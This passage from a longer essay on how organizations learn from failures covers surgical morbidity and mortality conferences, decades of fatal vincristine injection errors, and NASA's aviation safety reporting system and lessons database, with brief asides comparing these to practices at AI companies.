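A conference can teach only from the cases people bring to it. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, 2006) checked how many complications and deaths were brought to the conference at Massachusetts General, Codman's old hospital, by comparing them with data from a national quality program. Residents and senior surgeons in the general surgery division had selected cases for the conference in the usual way. For the quality program, a trained nurse had reviewed about a quarter of the patients from the same year using standard definitions.

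The conference figures implied that 0.9% of patients had died and 6.4% had suffered complications. The nurse's figures were 1.9% and 28.9%. The surgeons had missed about half the deaths and three-quarters of the complications, including some of every type.

According to The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings*, the nurse found 28 deaths in her sample, and the conferences had noted 14 of them. Of the other 14 patients, seven had died after moving to a medical ward or going home, when the surgeons were no longer looking after them. Six had died of their underlying disease, and the record for the last was incomplete. This breakdown suggests that the surgeons were not hiding their failures. Doctors who choose cases from memory will tend to miss whatever happens after the patient leaves. *Splenic Perforation Following Colonoscopy* cites a similar result, in which researchers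 who contacted patients 30 days after a colonoscopy found more complications than doctors had discussed at safety conferences.

In response to Hutter's presentation of the results, the surgeon David Flum argued that not every death has a lesson. Some of the patients had cancer that had spread through the abdomen, or a bowel that was already dead when the surgeons operated. That is a fair reason to leave out some deaths, but it doesn't explain why three-quarters of the complications were left out. Massachusetts General didn't rely on that argument and spent $100,000 on changes, including an online system for reporting any complication. It also started to review the national program's figures at its conferences.

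Errors that do no harm are even less likely to come up. Bernstein (2016), an orthopedic surgeon, gives the example of a surgeon who fails to prescribe treatment to prevent blood clots after an operation. No conference will discuss the error until one of his patients gets a clot, and by then he may have made it many times. *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* (François, Prate and colleagues, 2016) covers 59 French case conferences, in which only nine of 766 cases were near misses. The test run that almost deleted a customer database would have had little chance of getting on the agenda.

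A case much like Bernstein's example happened at Michigan. Doctors there sometimes ordered clot prevention while a patient was still in the recovery phase after surgery, and the electronic record dropped the order when the patient moved to a ward. Dermody and her colleagues write that residents had known about this for years and had worked out ways around it. Residents come and go, so each class had presumably taught the next. This preserved the knowledge but protected only patients whose doctor knew the workaround. Then a patient who had missed the treatment was discussed at a case conference, and within two weeks the hospital had changed the software so that the orders carried over automatically for every patient.

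Even cases that reach a conference may not lead to a discussion of errors. Pierluissi's observers followed 332 case presentations in 2000 and 2001 and found large differences between internal medicine and surgery.

| Findings of Pierluissi and colleagues | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 15% | 37% |
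| Cases in which a patient came to harm | 37% | 72% |
| Harmful errors that participants discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Errors that participants attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

Invited speakers took up 43% of conference time in internal medicine and none in surgery. UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003) reports that four of the ten error cases discussed in internal medicine involved mistakes by other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with nine of 80 in surgery. A typical participant would hear about seven errors a year in internal medicine and 44 in surgery, or about 21 over a three-year internal medicine residency and 220 over a five-year surgical one.

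The researchers suspected that much of the difference came from the rules, which required surgery programs, but not internal medicine programs, to discuss all deaths and complications every week. If so, a requirement to review every case of a certain kind works better than a general instruction to learn from mistakes. However, the figures are old, and Robert Wachter, who ran the medical service at one of the four hospitals, said in 2003 that many of the changes the researchers wanted had already happened.

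### What happens to the decisions

François and his colleagues have the best data on what departments do after a case conference. They read a year of documents from the 59 conferences, sat in on a meeting of each, and spent another year following every improvement the participants had decided on. Of the 282 improvements, the hospitals completed 66%, partly completed another 10% and did nothing about the remaining 24%. Only 53% had a person in charge and 34% had a deadline. For 26% of the improvements, the departments checked whether the change had worked.

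A completion rate of 66% is higher than many critics of these meetings would predict, but it probably overstates how often agreed improvements are completed. The researchers could follow only decisions that they had witnessed or that someone had written down, and 24% of the conferences kept no record of their decisions. An improvement that people agreed on aloud and then forgot would be missing from the data. The researchers found no improvements from 17 of the 59 conferences, and only eight conferences reviewed earlier decisions at each meeting.

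Conferences that recorded their decisions scored much higher on the study's index of effectiveness. This is weaker evidence for keeping records than it appears, because part of the difference comes from how the index is calculated. The index rises with the number of improvements the researchers could identify, and written decisions are easier to identify.

Reviews of deaths elsewhere show a similar gap between deciding on changes and making them. *It might be a statistic to me, but every death matters* looked at how hospitals and clinics in four African countries reviewed the deaths of mothers and babies. Of these facilities, 79% said they gave each follow-up action to a particular person with a deadline, but only 44% could show any change they had made as a result, and 28% had a written system for tracking the actions. In England, *NHS 'Learning from Deaths' reports* found that 30 of 222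 hospital trusts reported no action in the first year of a national program that asked them to describe what they had done or would do.

The remedy may be fairly simple. *Cyclic workflow to improve implementation of learning points* describes ten case conferences that assigned each task to a named professional and usually checked on it at the next meeting. Staff finished 37 of the 39 tasks. The other two belonged to people in another department, whom the organizers found harder to motivate. The study was small and had no comparison group, but the two failures illustrate how little influence a conference has over people who don't attend it. Many of the causes a conference uncovers lie in other departments. SASGOG (2022), a society of academic obstetricians and gynecologists, notes that some conferences set aside five to ten minutes at every session to review progress on earlier changes.

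Old cases are harder to find than they should be. Steel and her colleagues reviewed several studies in which case conferences were not connected to the hospital's main system for reporting incidents. In one study, residents were more likely to bring a problem to the conference than to enter it in that system. The hospital's official records would then lack many of the cases its doctors had discussed most carefully. After the clot-prevention case and others like it, the Michigan department built its own database of cases that needed system-level changes, so staff could track what came of them.

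### Legal protection and its cost

If a surgeon admits a mistake in front of colleagues, a patient's lawyer could use the admission as evidence. To reduce doctors' fear of this, nearly every American state has some form of *peer-review privilege*, which keeps the records of qualifying medical review meetings out of malpractice suits. The privilege generally covers what doctors say in the review but not the underlying facts, so a patient can still obtain her chart, and her lawyer can still question the surgeon about the operation. The details vary by state, and federal courts have generally refused to apply the privilege to federal claims, such as those for discrimination.

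Congress added national protection with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can choose to work with a *patient safety organization*, an outside body that collects and analyzes reports from many providers. Material the hospital prepares for that work becomes "patient safety work product", which lawyers generally can't subpoena or use in court, with narrow exceptions that include some criminal cases. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals it in a form that identifies people can face a fine. The protection doesn't cover medical records, so a hospital can't hide a chart by sending a copy to a patient safety organization.

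Doctors have good reason to want this protection, and it probably makes some of them more candid. But the nurses Edmondson studied were afraid of their managers, and a law about lawsuits doesn't stop a manager from holding a mistake against a nurse. A hospital that wants to keep its privilege also has to limit who sees the records, and its lawyers may prefer that staff write down very little. As a result, a doctor at another hospital who is about to make the same mistake won't hear that it has happened before. Hospitals in different places repeated one fatal injection error for decades.

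The 2005 Act offers a way around this by letting patient safety organizations compare reports from different hospitals, much as the Baltimore committee did. Information that no longer identifies anyone can also circulate more freely. Journals offer another way. By 2003, Wachter and Kaveh Shojania were editing a federally sponsored online journal that served as a national case conference, publishing cases with expert commentary. Removing identifying details makes a case safe to share, but it can also remove the local circumstances that explain why the error happened.

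### Redesigned conferences

Doctors in Ottawa redesigned their case conferences after deciding that the old ones achieved little. An EMOttawa (2018) post describes monthly meetings where doctors "awkwardly presented" unusual cases, many of them unpreventable, and left feeling that nothing would change. The hospital's analysis found that the meetings had unclear goals, presenters had no guidance, and there was no process for acting on the issues raised.

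Under the new model, a case has to involve harm or a near miss, be preventable and offer a lesson about thinking errors or the system. The presenter divides the time equally among the story, the analysis and discussion. The session ends with "bottom lines", short statements of what the group could do. EMOttawa warns against concluding that "we should try harder next time", and tells presenters that some kinds of fix work much better than others. Safety specialists usually rank automation and equipment that prevents an error well above training and reminders.

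*Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model* (Kwok, Calder and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of the model in 24 clinical groups with 1,584 physicians. The median quality score of the conferences rose from 12 to 20 out of 24. In online surveys, the share of participants who said system problems were discussed rose from 42% to 62%. The new conferences led directly to 45 action items, compared with none before.

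The quality score is weak evidence because the same team designed both the model and the score, and the score measures how closely a conference follows the model. The 45 action items are more persuasive, but they average fewer than two for each of the 24 groups, and the study had no comparison group that kept the old format.

At Michigan, Dermody and her colleagues gave presenters a template of eight slides, including one for causes and one for suggested actions. They surveyed the audience at three conferences before the change and three after. Ratings rose in nearly every category. The average score for how clear the reason for choosing the case was rose from 3.55 to 3.92. The smallest improvement was in identifying corrective actions, from 3.61 to 3.80. The number of responses fell by about half, from 127 to 61, so the second group may have been more enthusiastic.

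Some hospitals do much of the investigation outside the meeting. Szostek, Wieland and Loertscher (2010), in *A systems approach to morbidity and mortality conference*, used a structured audit to help residents see how the hospital's systems had contributed to a case, and found that it made improvements easier to discuss. François and his colleagues cite an estimate of 35 hours for one such audit. A surgery department that discusses every complication each week can't spend that long on each, so it has to choose between covering many cases briefly and understanding a few well.

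Morbidity and mortality conferences often leave out nurses. Senior doctors and residents made up most of the attendees at the French conferences, and in the typical department only 8% of nurses attended at least one meeting in a year. Werthman and Steen (2025), in *Design of a Nursing Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, report that most American burn centers exclude nurses or barely include them, even when the case involves a nursing error. Mixed groups discuss how the work is organized more often than doctors meeting on their own, who tend to discuss clinical decisions. Samost-Williams, Rosen and Hannenberg (2023), in *Perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences*, reviewed studies of conferences for whole surgical teams and concluded that these conferences generally improved both safety and education.

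### Do patients benefit?

Most reviewers are more cautious than that. Beaulieu-Jones, Wilson and Howard (2023), in *Defining a high-quality and effective morbidity and mortality conference*, recommend preparation, a balance between presentation and discussion, formal channels for making improvements, and a culture of safety. But according to Dermody and her colleagues, that review covered fewer than 60 studies, most of average quality. Steel and her colleagues found too little evidence to say what works best. Of the 16 studies they reviewed, 13 were surveys, mostly of people who ran or attended the meetings. They excluded studies of patient outcomes, so their review can't show whether the conferences help patients.

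The studies that did follow patients had mixed results. François and his colleagues cite a few single-hospital studies in which pneumonia or cardiac arrests became less common, and others that found no improvement. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, an overview of the practice, concludes that there is no definitive evidence that the meetings achieve their aims, and that it is very hard to separate their effect from that of everything else a hospital does.

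Even a worthwhile effect of these conferences on deaths would be hard to detect. Suppose better conferences reduced deaths after surgery by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 73,000 patients before the change and as many after it. The division that Hutter studied had 5,905 patients in a year, so it would need about 12 years of data for each period. By then, nearly all its residents and much of its surgical technique would have changed. The lack of evidence that the meetings save lives is therefore a poor reason to abolish them, although anyone who is sure that they do save lives should be distrusted.

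Defenders of the traditional conference say critics judge it by the wrong standard. Flum thought Hutter's results sounded its "death knell", but also said that it was "never really intended to be a surveillance system". Russell sees it partly as an affirmation of surgical culture and heritage. For Liu (2005), it is a place where residents can learn to deal with errors, a subject many doctors avoid because they find it so unpleasant. If the conference is meant for teaching, the deaths missing from the Massachusetts General conferences matter less, because a teacher can pick the most instructive cases.

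The reply is reasonable, but if the conferences are meant to teach, some of the other findings look worse. Seven errors a year give a resident in internal medicine very little to learn from, and senior doctors who don't admit their own errors set a poor example. Most of the evidence that the conferences teach also comes from participants' own reports. In Mayo's surveys, 85% of respondents said that the conference had improved their ability to prevent or handle similar cases, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they did better in later cases.

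Steel and her colleagues describe a survey of 129 North American surgery departments. The researchers who ran it suggested that seeing the conference as education leads departments to put less effort into records and reports.

On the other hand, residents take what they learned to their next job. A surgeon who trained at Michigan can check whether her new hospital's software also drops the orders for clot prevention, and no privilege law prevents her. A hospital that never hires anyone from Michigan has to find the flaw itself, unless someone on its staff reads the article by Dermody and her colleagues.

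## A fatal injection error that hospitals kept repeating

Publishing a case doesn't guarantee that other hospitals will learn from it. Doctors first reported a fatal mistake with the cancer drug vincristine in 1968 and were publishing good advice on how to prevent it by 1978, but hospitals kept making it for decades.

Vincristine treats leukemia and some other cancers by stopping cells from dividing. Doctors inject it into a vein. If they inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord instead (an *intrathecal* injection), it destroys nerve tissue and almost always kills the patient.

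Researchers had some warning of the danger before it killed a patient. *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* (Noble and Donaldson, 2010) reports that by 1963 a tiny dose of vincristine, injected into the fluid at the base of a dog's brain, had killed the animal. Five years later, a young leukemia patient received a spinal injection of the drug by mistake and died after three days. *Preventing intrathecal administration of vincristine* (Gilbar and Carrington, 2004) cites the report of her case, which appeared in a neuropathology journal. A ward nurse or pharmacist was unlikely to come across it there, and its title referred to "neuronal changes" without indicating that anyone had made an error.

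By 2007, Noble and Donaldson had counted 58 cases worldwide, and they believed several others had gone unreported. The Department of Health's *An organisation with a memory* (2000) found 13 spinal injection accidents in Britain since 1985. Twelve involved vincristine or a close chemical relative, and at least ten of those patients died. In *Patient safety and a just culture* (2019), the Medical Defence Union, which defends doctors accused of malpractice, reports 11 deaths from vincristine in the 16 years to 2001. Nobody could give an exact number because Britain had no complete central record of these accidents.

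Even 58 cases is very few for a drug that hospitals around the world have used since the 1960s. Noble and Donaldson think a given institution is likely to have this accident only once. A hospital therefore can't learn to prevent it from its own experience, because its case conference will have nothing to discuss until a patient is already dying. The warning has to come from another hospital and last through years without an accident.

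### The same two syringes

In nearly every case the Department of Health reviewed, the patient was due to receive methotrexate into the spine and vincristine or a related drug into a vein. Both drugs came in syringes that fitted a spinal needle, and someone either mixed up the two syringes or injected both into the spine.

In one case published in 1994, the pharmacy sent both syringes to the ward in the same clear plastic bag. The junior doctor, with a student nurse assisting, injected both drugs into the spine and later admitted not reading the labels. The data sheet for one brand of vincristine also had boxed warnings in three places, and ready-filled syringes came in a wrapper that read "Fatal if given intrathecally."

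A boy's death in 1997 shows how a hospital can have the right rule and still make the mistake. The cancer ward was full, so the hospital put him on a ward that treated various conditions. Hospital policy was to keep the two drugs apart at all times, but staff on that ward didn't know this. A housekeeper brought both drugs up together and told staff that both should go to the operating theatre.

The boy had eaten when he should have been fasting, so staff moved the procedure from the morning to the afternoon. The doctor who was supposed to give the injection had booked the afternoon off and assumed a colleague would take over. That colleague couldn't leave his own ward and didn't know both drugs had gone to theatre, so he told the anesthetist to go ahead. The anesthetist knew how to give spinal injections but had never given chemotherapy. He put the methotrexate into a vein and the vincristine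 into the spine, and the boy died five days later.

### A deadline of 2001

An expert committee under Liam Donaldson, then England's chief medical officer, wrote *An organisation with a memory*. Donaldson later co-wrote the 40-year history with Noble. The committee distinguished passive learning, in which an organization identifies a lesson, from active learning, in which it changes what people do. It argued that an organization hasn't learned effectively if it concentrates on a problem for a while and then forgets it when "key personnel move on".

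One of the committee's examples is a railway fire whose lesson didn't reach the people who later needed it. In 1973, bed linen left on an electric heater caught fire in a sleeping car on the Glasgow to London line. British Rail apparently didn't tell its Western Region, where all the sleeping cars had steam heating. The region later converted its cars to electric heating, and nobody thought to mention the fire. In 1978, linen against a heater started a fire in one of those cars at Taunton, and 12 passengers died.

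The committee recommended that the health department set up a group to eliminate deaths and paralysis from spinal injection errors by 2001, rather than only issue another warning.

### Wayne Jowett

On January 4, 2001, two junior doctors at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old who had largely recovered from leukemia. He died just over three weeks later. *Not again*, a commentary written while he was dying, noted that the chief medical officer had singled out this error for elimination less than a year before.

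Brian Toft, an accident investigator from outside medicine who had sat on Donaldson's committee, led the Department of Health's *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen’s Medical Centre* (2001). Toft described the death as a "socio-technical systems failure", and Noble and Donaldson credit him with identifying more than 40 weaknesses in the hospital's system.

The hospital knew about the danger, and its doctors had changed the treatment schedule so that patients received the spinal drug one day and vincristine the next. But nurses had begun routinely asking the pharmacy to send both drugs together, to save patients inconvenience, and the pharmacists agreed because they didn't want to be accused of compromising care. In Jowett's case, a pharmacist had written "send separately" in the log, but the drugs still arrived in one clear bag.

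The supervising consultants didn't know that the hospital had a code of practice on drugs. Two versions of the ward's guidelines were in circulation, and the one for new registrars left out the instruction never to give both drugs on the same day. The guidelines also didn't mention that vincristine injected into the spine is usually fatal.

Most of the doctors involved were new. The registrar, the more senior of the two who gave the injection, had started three days earlier. He was supposed to spend two weeks shadowing a colleague, but the staff weren't sure what "shadowing" allowed him to do, and the colleague wasn't at work that day. The junior doctor had two months' experience in hematology and didn't know what vincristine does in the spine. A consultant who had been filling in for four months said that he and another consultant had warned junior doctors about it on a ward round two days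 before, but several doctors who were there disputed this.

Jowett arrived late, and two senior ward staff went home without telling the registrar. A nurse found the bag in a refrigerator, checked the patient's name on the syringes and handed it over, assuming the doctors would check the rest. Each doctor assumed the other knew more than he did. The registrar read out the name, drug and dose from the label, but not the route. When he passed over the second syringe, the junior doctor asked whether the vincristine was meant to go into the spine, and the registrar missed the significance of the question.

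Several people at the hospital could have explained why the two drugs had to be kept apart. The safeguards worked only if those people explained this to each new doctor, and nobody made sure they did.

### Labels and alerts

Better labels and repeated warnings did not end the error in the United States. After several American cases, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended better labeling. In 1994, 26 years after the first death, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first international advisory on the error and reported that the new labels had eliminated the error in the United States since 1991. The next American case came in 1995. A US medication-safety institute issued alerts in 1998 and 2000, and doctors reported two more American deaths in 2003 and 2005.

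The WHO's mistake is easy to repeat. If a country normally has one such accident every few years, three years without one is weak evidence that anything has changed. A label also works only if staff read it every time, and they are often in a hurry and believe they already have the right drug.

Prosecutors charged two doctors with manslaughter after a British death in 1990, and later charged the registrar who supervised Jowett's injection. The threat of prison can't make a doctor avoid a danger he doesn't know about. That is a better argument against prosecution than the MDU's, which argues that prosecuting doctors didn't help because the deaths continued. The MDU has an obvious interest in saying so, and the timing proves little, since British deaths stopped after Jowett's case, which also led to a prosecution.

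### Rules that keep newcomers out

In November 2001, the health department issued national guidance based on Toft's report. The Chief Medical Officer's *CMO Annual Report 2004* describes the guidance as much stricter than anything before it. Each hospital had to keep a register of staff it had certified as trained and competent to carry out tasks involving spinal chemotherapy.

Three years later, every hospital said it was following the guidance, but an independent review found that only half were. This should worry anyone who relies on organizations to report whether they have carried out their corrective actions.

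Yet the deaths stopped, and the MDU knew of none in Britain between January 2001 and 2019. If deaths had continued at the earlier rate of 11 in 16 years, Britain would have had about five more by August 2008, when the national safety agency told hospitals to change how they prepared the drug for adults and teenagers. At that rate, the chance of having none by luck would be about one in 200. This assumes that reporting was equally complete in both periods, but it is still decent evidence that something changed before hospitals had much physical protection.

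The strict rules probably deserve much of the credit, along with the publicity over Jowett's death. Unlike a warning, a register doesn't depend on a new doctor understanding the danger. A doctor three days into the job isn't on the register, so he can't give the injection, even if no one has told him why.

But the hazard was still there. Franklin, Panesar and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying systems failures in the pathway to a catastrophic event*, searched nine million safety reports from England and Wales, filed between 2003 and 2013, for problems with these drugs in patients who were also receiving spinal medication. They found 38, none of which had caused harm. The most common failure, which had also contributed to Jowett's death, was not keeping the two drugs apart. Staff hadn't separated them enough in time in 16 reports, and hadn't separated them in place in eight. Six reports described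 problems that the national rules didn't cover. Since hospitals don't report every near miss, the true number was probably higher.

Rules like these also need constant upkeep. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Appendix 2 record of receipt of documents*, used with a protocol dated December 2024, is a form for staff to sign to confirm that they have read the protocol and two national documents from 2008. Copies go into their personnel files and to the head of their profession. A hospital that let this paperwork lapse might not notice any difference for years.

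National rules also don't protect patients in other countries. When a patient in Hong Kong died after the same error in 2007, the Hospital Authority there held an inquiry. It recommended specially trained staff, separate prescription sheets, formal checks and separate containers for spinal drugs. Toft had recommended much the same six years earlier, and doctors in Texas had advised clear labels and separate treatment areas in 1978.

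### Bags and connectors

A hospital can instead make the mistake physically difficult, for example by diluting vincristine in a small infusion bag, or *minibag*, that drips into a vein. The ward then has no vincristine syringe to confuse with the spinal one, and injecting a whole bag through a spinal needle would be almost impossible. The pharmacy still has to prepare the drug this way every time, but preventing the error no longer depends on the doctor at the bedside remembering the danger.

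Hospitals were slow to adopt minibags, even though the measure is simple. In a survey by the US medication-safety institute in December 2005, only a quarter of the 418 respondents used them. The WHO recommended them in 2007, just after the Hong Kong death, and Hong Kong's hospitals adopted them. When Britain's safety agency issued its notice in 2008, it had found no reported case of the error involving a minibag. This is only weak evidence that minibags prevent the error, which is so rare, and minibags were still so uncommon, that there would probably have been few or no cases even if they gave no protection.

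The strongest barrier is a spinal needle that doesn't fit an ordinary syringe. Toft's inquiry recommended one in 2001. In a parliamentary debate the following year, recorded in Hansard's *Medical Liability*, one speaker said such a design would be "technologically easy". Getting one into hospitals proved much harder, and nine years after Toft's report, Noble and Donaldson were still describing slow progress. Designing a new system of connections was complicated, standards varied between countries, and manufacturers saw little demand. The MDU says the new connectors arrived in 2009 and 2011, but the safety agency notices it cites for those dates don't show when hospitals switched. Japan reportedly changed its syringe connectors within a year of a patient's death, so some of the British delay was probably avoidable.

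Britain's record isn't a clean test of whether connectors prevent these deaths, because the deaths there had stopped before hospitals had the connectors. The history supports the more limited conclusion that written warnings repeatedly failed when staff changed or when the patient was on a different ward or in a different country. A barrier built into the equipment depends less on people's memory, as does an automatic test at an AI company.

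Whoever repairs such a barrier still has to understand how it works. The Department of Health's report describes a psychiatric ward with curtain rails designed to collapse under a person's weight. One rail collapsed and saved a patient's life, but someone then repaired it incorrectly. When another patient later tried to hang himself from it, the rail held, and he died.

Connectors also can't stop an error that nobody designed them for. In 2007, vincristine contaminated two drugs that doctors normally inject into the spine, both made at a factory in Shanghai. Investigators eventually linked the contamination to 193 patients, more than three times as many as in all the known earlier cases combined. Many of the 193 were paralyzed. The doctors had chosen the correct syringe and route, so the new connectors would have fitted and allowed the injections.

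## Aviation's confidential reports and NASA's lessons database

Hospitals that had never had a vincristine accident often didn't hear about the danger from those that had. American aviation had the same weakness until the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

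The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 and soon asked NASA to take over the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and pilots have sent it more than two million reports. NASA also keeps the Lessons Learned Information System, an archive for its own staff that many of the agency's managers have ignored.

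### From a report to a warning

Anyone who works in aviation can send a report to ASRS, even if nothing went badly wrong. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days to decide how urgent it is and whether it deserves a fuller analysis. If several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record.

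Analysts assign codes from a fixed list of categories to the reports they analyze fully, so that people can search for similar events later. They may also phone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then cuts the strip with the reporter's name and address off the top of the form and sends it back as proof of filing. It deletes its copy of those details, puts the anonymous record in a public database and destroys the original report.

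After that, nobody can ask the reporter questions, so the phone call is the last chance to get the kind of context that the Dutch plant reports lacked. Only the reports that analysts choose for fuller analysis enter the database, and NASA keeps just a broad classification of the rest.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing chart, the analysts send an alert to whoever is in charge of it. In 2023 they sent one about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport answered that it would enlarge a painted X and move it, so that pilots wouldn't mistake the area for one in use. NASA can't order such changes. By April 2026 it had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

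Its monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, reaches people who would never search a database. Since 1979 it has printed excerpts from reports in the reporters' own words. In the August 2026 issue, NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace*, a private pilot describes trying to fly under the controlled airspace around Monterey, California, and ending up inside it. The pilot couldn't reach the controllers by radio, descended to stay below the restricted area, then turned to follow the coast because the plane carried no life-saving equipment for a landing at sea. Unlike a checklist, such an account gives readers the history behind the lesson.

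### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Monterey pilot was admitting to breaking a federal rule. To encourage such reports, the FAA waives the penalty for some violations if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. It may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license.

The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly. Nor does it cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) points out that people can file as many reports as they like. A pilot who has reported ten mistakes without facing enforcement action can still use the waiver for an eleventh.

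Immunity would be worth less if the FAA could search the reports for violations. The FAA gave NASA the job of collecting them because, in words quoted by AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program." NASA knows a lot about flying and has no power over a pilot's license. The nurses in Edmondson's study, by contrast, had to report their errors to the managers who could punish them. Copying the system for AI companies would require a similarly knowledgeable outsider. The confidentiality isn't absolute, because NASA passes on reports that involve crimes, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

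### Why the counts are not rates

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days in the 1970s. It averaged 8,841 a month in 2023 and received 11,992 in June 2026. The increase reflects more flights, online reporting, and some airline programs sending their reports to NASA electronically, rather than a 30-fold rise in danger. The number of reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. It dropped by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

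Calculating a rate requires the number of events and the number of flights, but ASRS has only a count of the people who chose to report. According to the FAA, people might not report because they haven't heard of the program, their part of the industry has less motivation to report, or the event didn't seem serious. Someone who fears a penalty has an extra reason to file. In June 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent about 13 times as many reports as controllers did, but that doesn't mean they made 13 times as many mistakes.

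NASA doesn't verify the reports either. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. The agency therefore advises against using ASRS to measure trends. It recommends ASRS for finding hazards that deserve a closer look, which one good report can be enough to reveal.

NASA credits the system with contributing to several important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight. NASA is assessing its own program here, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

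### The collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The Associated Press's *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* found scores of ASRS reports from the previous two decades about near misses and crowded skies over the capital. Pilots had repeatedly complained that military helicopters came too close to passenger jets.

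Other archives held similar warnings. Homendy (2026) chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, and presents its analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport through a separate program for airline employees in less than five years, or about 18 a year. Radar data, which don't depend on anyone's decision to report, showed that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airplanes an average of 5.6 times a month. The FAA had the radar data but hadn't used them to track close encounters.

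After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. The group kept making similar proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation of why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous areas as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

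The controllers had noticed the danger, investigated it and chosen a corrective action, but they lacked the authority to carry it out. The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to act on such recommendations. The FAA took that part of the route off its charts within seven weeks of the crash.

The helicopter operators could have acted too, but most didn't know how often their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. Confidential reporting can make such feedback harder, because ASRS protects the identity of everyone involved in an event, including the crew of the other aircraft. Warning those people while keeping reports candid requires a second channel. The NTSB recommended that the FAA create a process to notify both parties promptly.

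The airport tower had also dropped a record-keeping requirement. Until 2023, a supervisor who gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airplanes had to write down the time and the reason. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both, although enough staff were available to split the job. The NTSB concluded that without the paperwork, supervisors were less likely to think about the risk. The log entry would have looked unnecessary to anyone who didn't know its purpose.

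OpenAI also had early alerts before the Hugging Face breach, but having them on file did not guarantee action. The August 2026 bulletin suggests that aviation still has this problem. In it, a controller begs "any entity that cares about safety" to review an approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, where small planes can cross the path of descending jets without talking to anyone. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller writes.

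### NASA's own lessons

NASA's internal archive has had the more basic problem that few people look at it. The Lessons Learned Information System began on paper in 1992 and went online two years later. Congress became interested in it after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. One of them, the Mars Polar Lander, couldn't transmit data during its descent, so engineers had little evidence of what had gone wrong. GAO's *NASA* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, notes that the earlier failure of Mars Observer had already shown why spacecraft need to transmit data at critical moments.

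The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes how a lesson gets into the database. A committee at one of NASA's research or flight centers is supposed to check the lesson, with an expert's help if necessary, and write a recommendation. The center then clears it on export restrictions, patents, legal issues and public relations. Headquarters reviews it, and a curator uploads it.

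These checks should make a lesson more reliable than a pilot's unverified report. But a manager who submits a lesson about a mistake must send it through the organization that decides on promotions, and gets no immunity. One manager told GAO that people "are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up".

GAO surveyed all 192 NASA program and project managers in 2001, and 115 replied. Nextgov's *Fundamental weaknesses exist in how NASA program and project managers collect* (2001) gives the share of managers who had ever applied a lesson from NASA's lessons database.

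| Managers' answers in GAO's survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Hadn't heard of the database before the survey | 27% |
| Had submitted a lesson in the past two years | 23% |
| Had applied a lesson from the database | 17.5% |
| Said NASA's systems didn't bring them the right lessons at the right time | 58% |
| Found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 53% |

Managers said they had no time, feared looking incompetent and couldn't find anything relevant. The database held more than 900 lessons on topics from management to technical failures, and nobody checked whether the old ones still applied. One official said reviewing them all took about two weeks. Managers had to search for lessons themselves, whereas ASRS sends alerts to the people who can use them. GAO noted that the Department of Energy already emailed important lessons to its staff automatically.

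Most managers learned from project reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues instead, and their most popular suggestion for improvement was more mentoring. Mentoring makes sense for someone with a question today, but it helps the agency less over time, since NASA was also worried about losing the experienced staff who would do it.

Ten years later, the Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 recent missions. Sixteen had used the database, but only six of them called it useful. One who had searched without success said "we were able to say that we had checked this box." Several thought their projects were too unusual for old lessons to help. Twelve of the 28 had contributed a lesson, and only ten knew about the relevant requirement in NASA's project rules.

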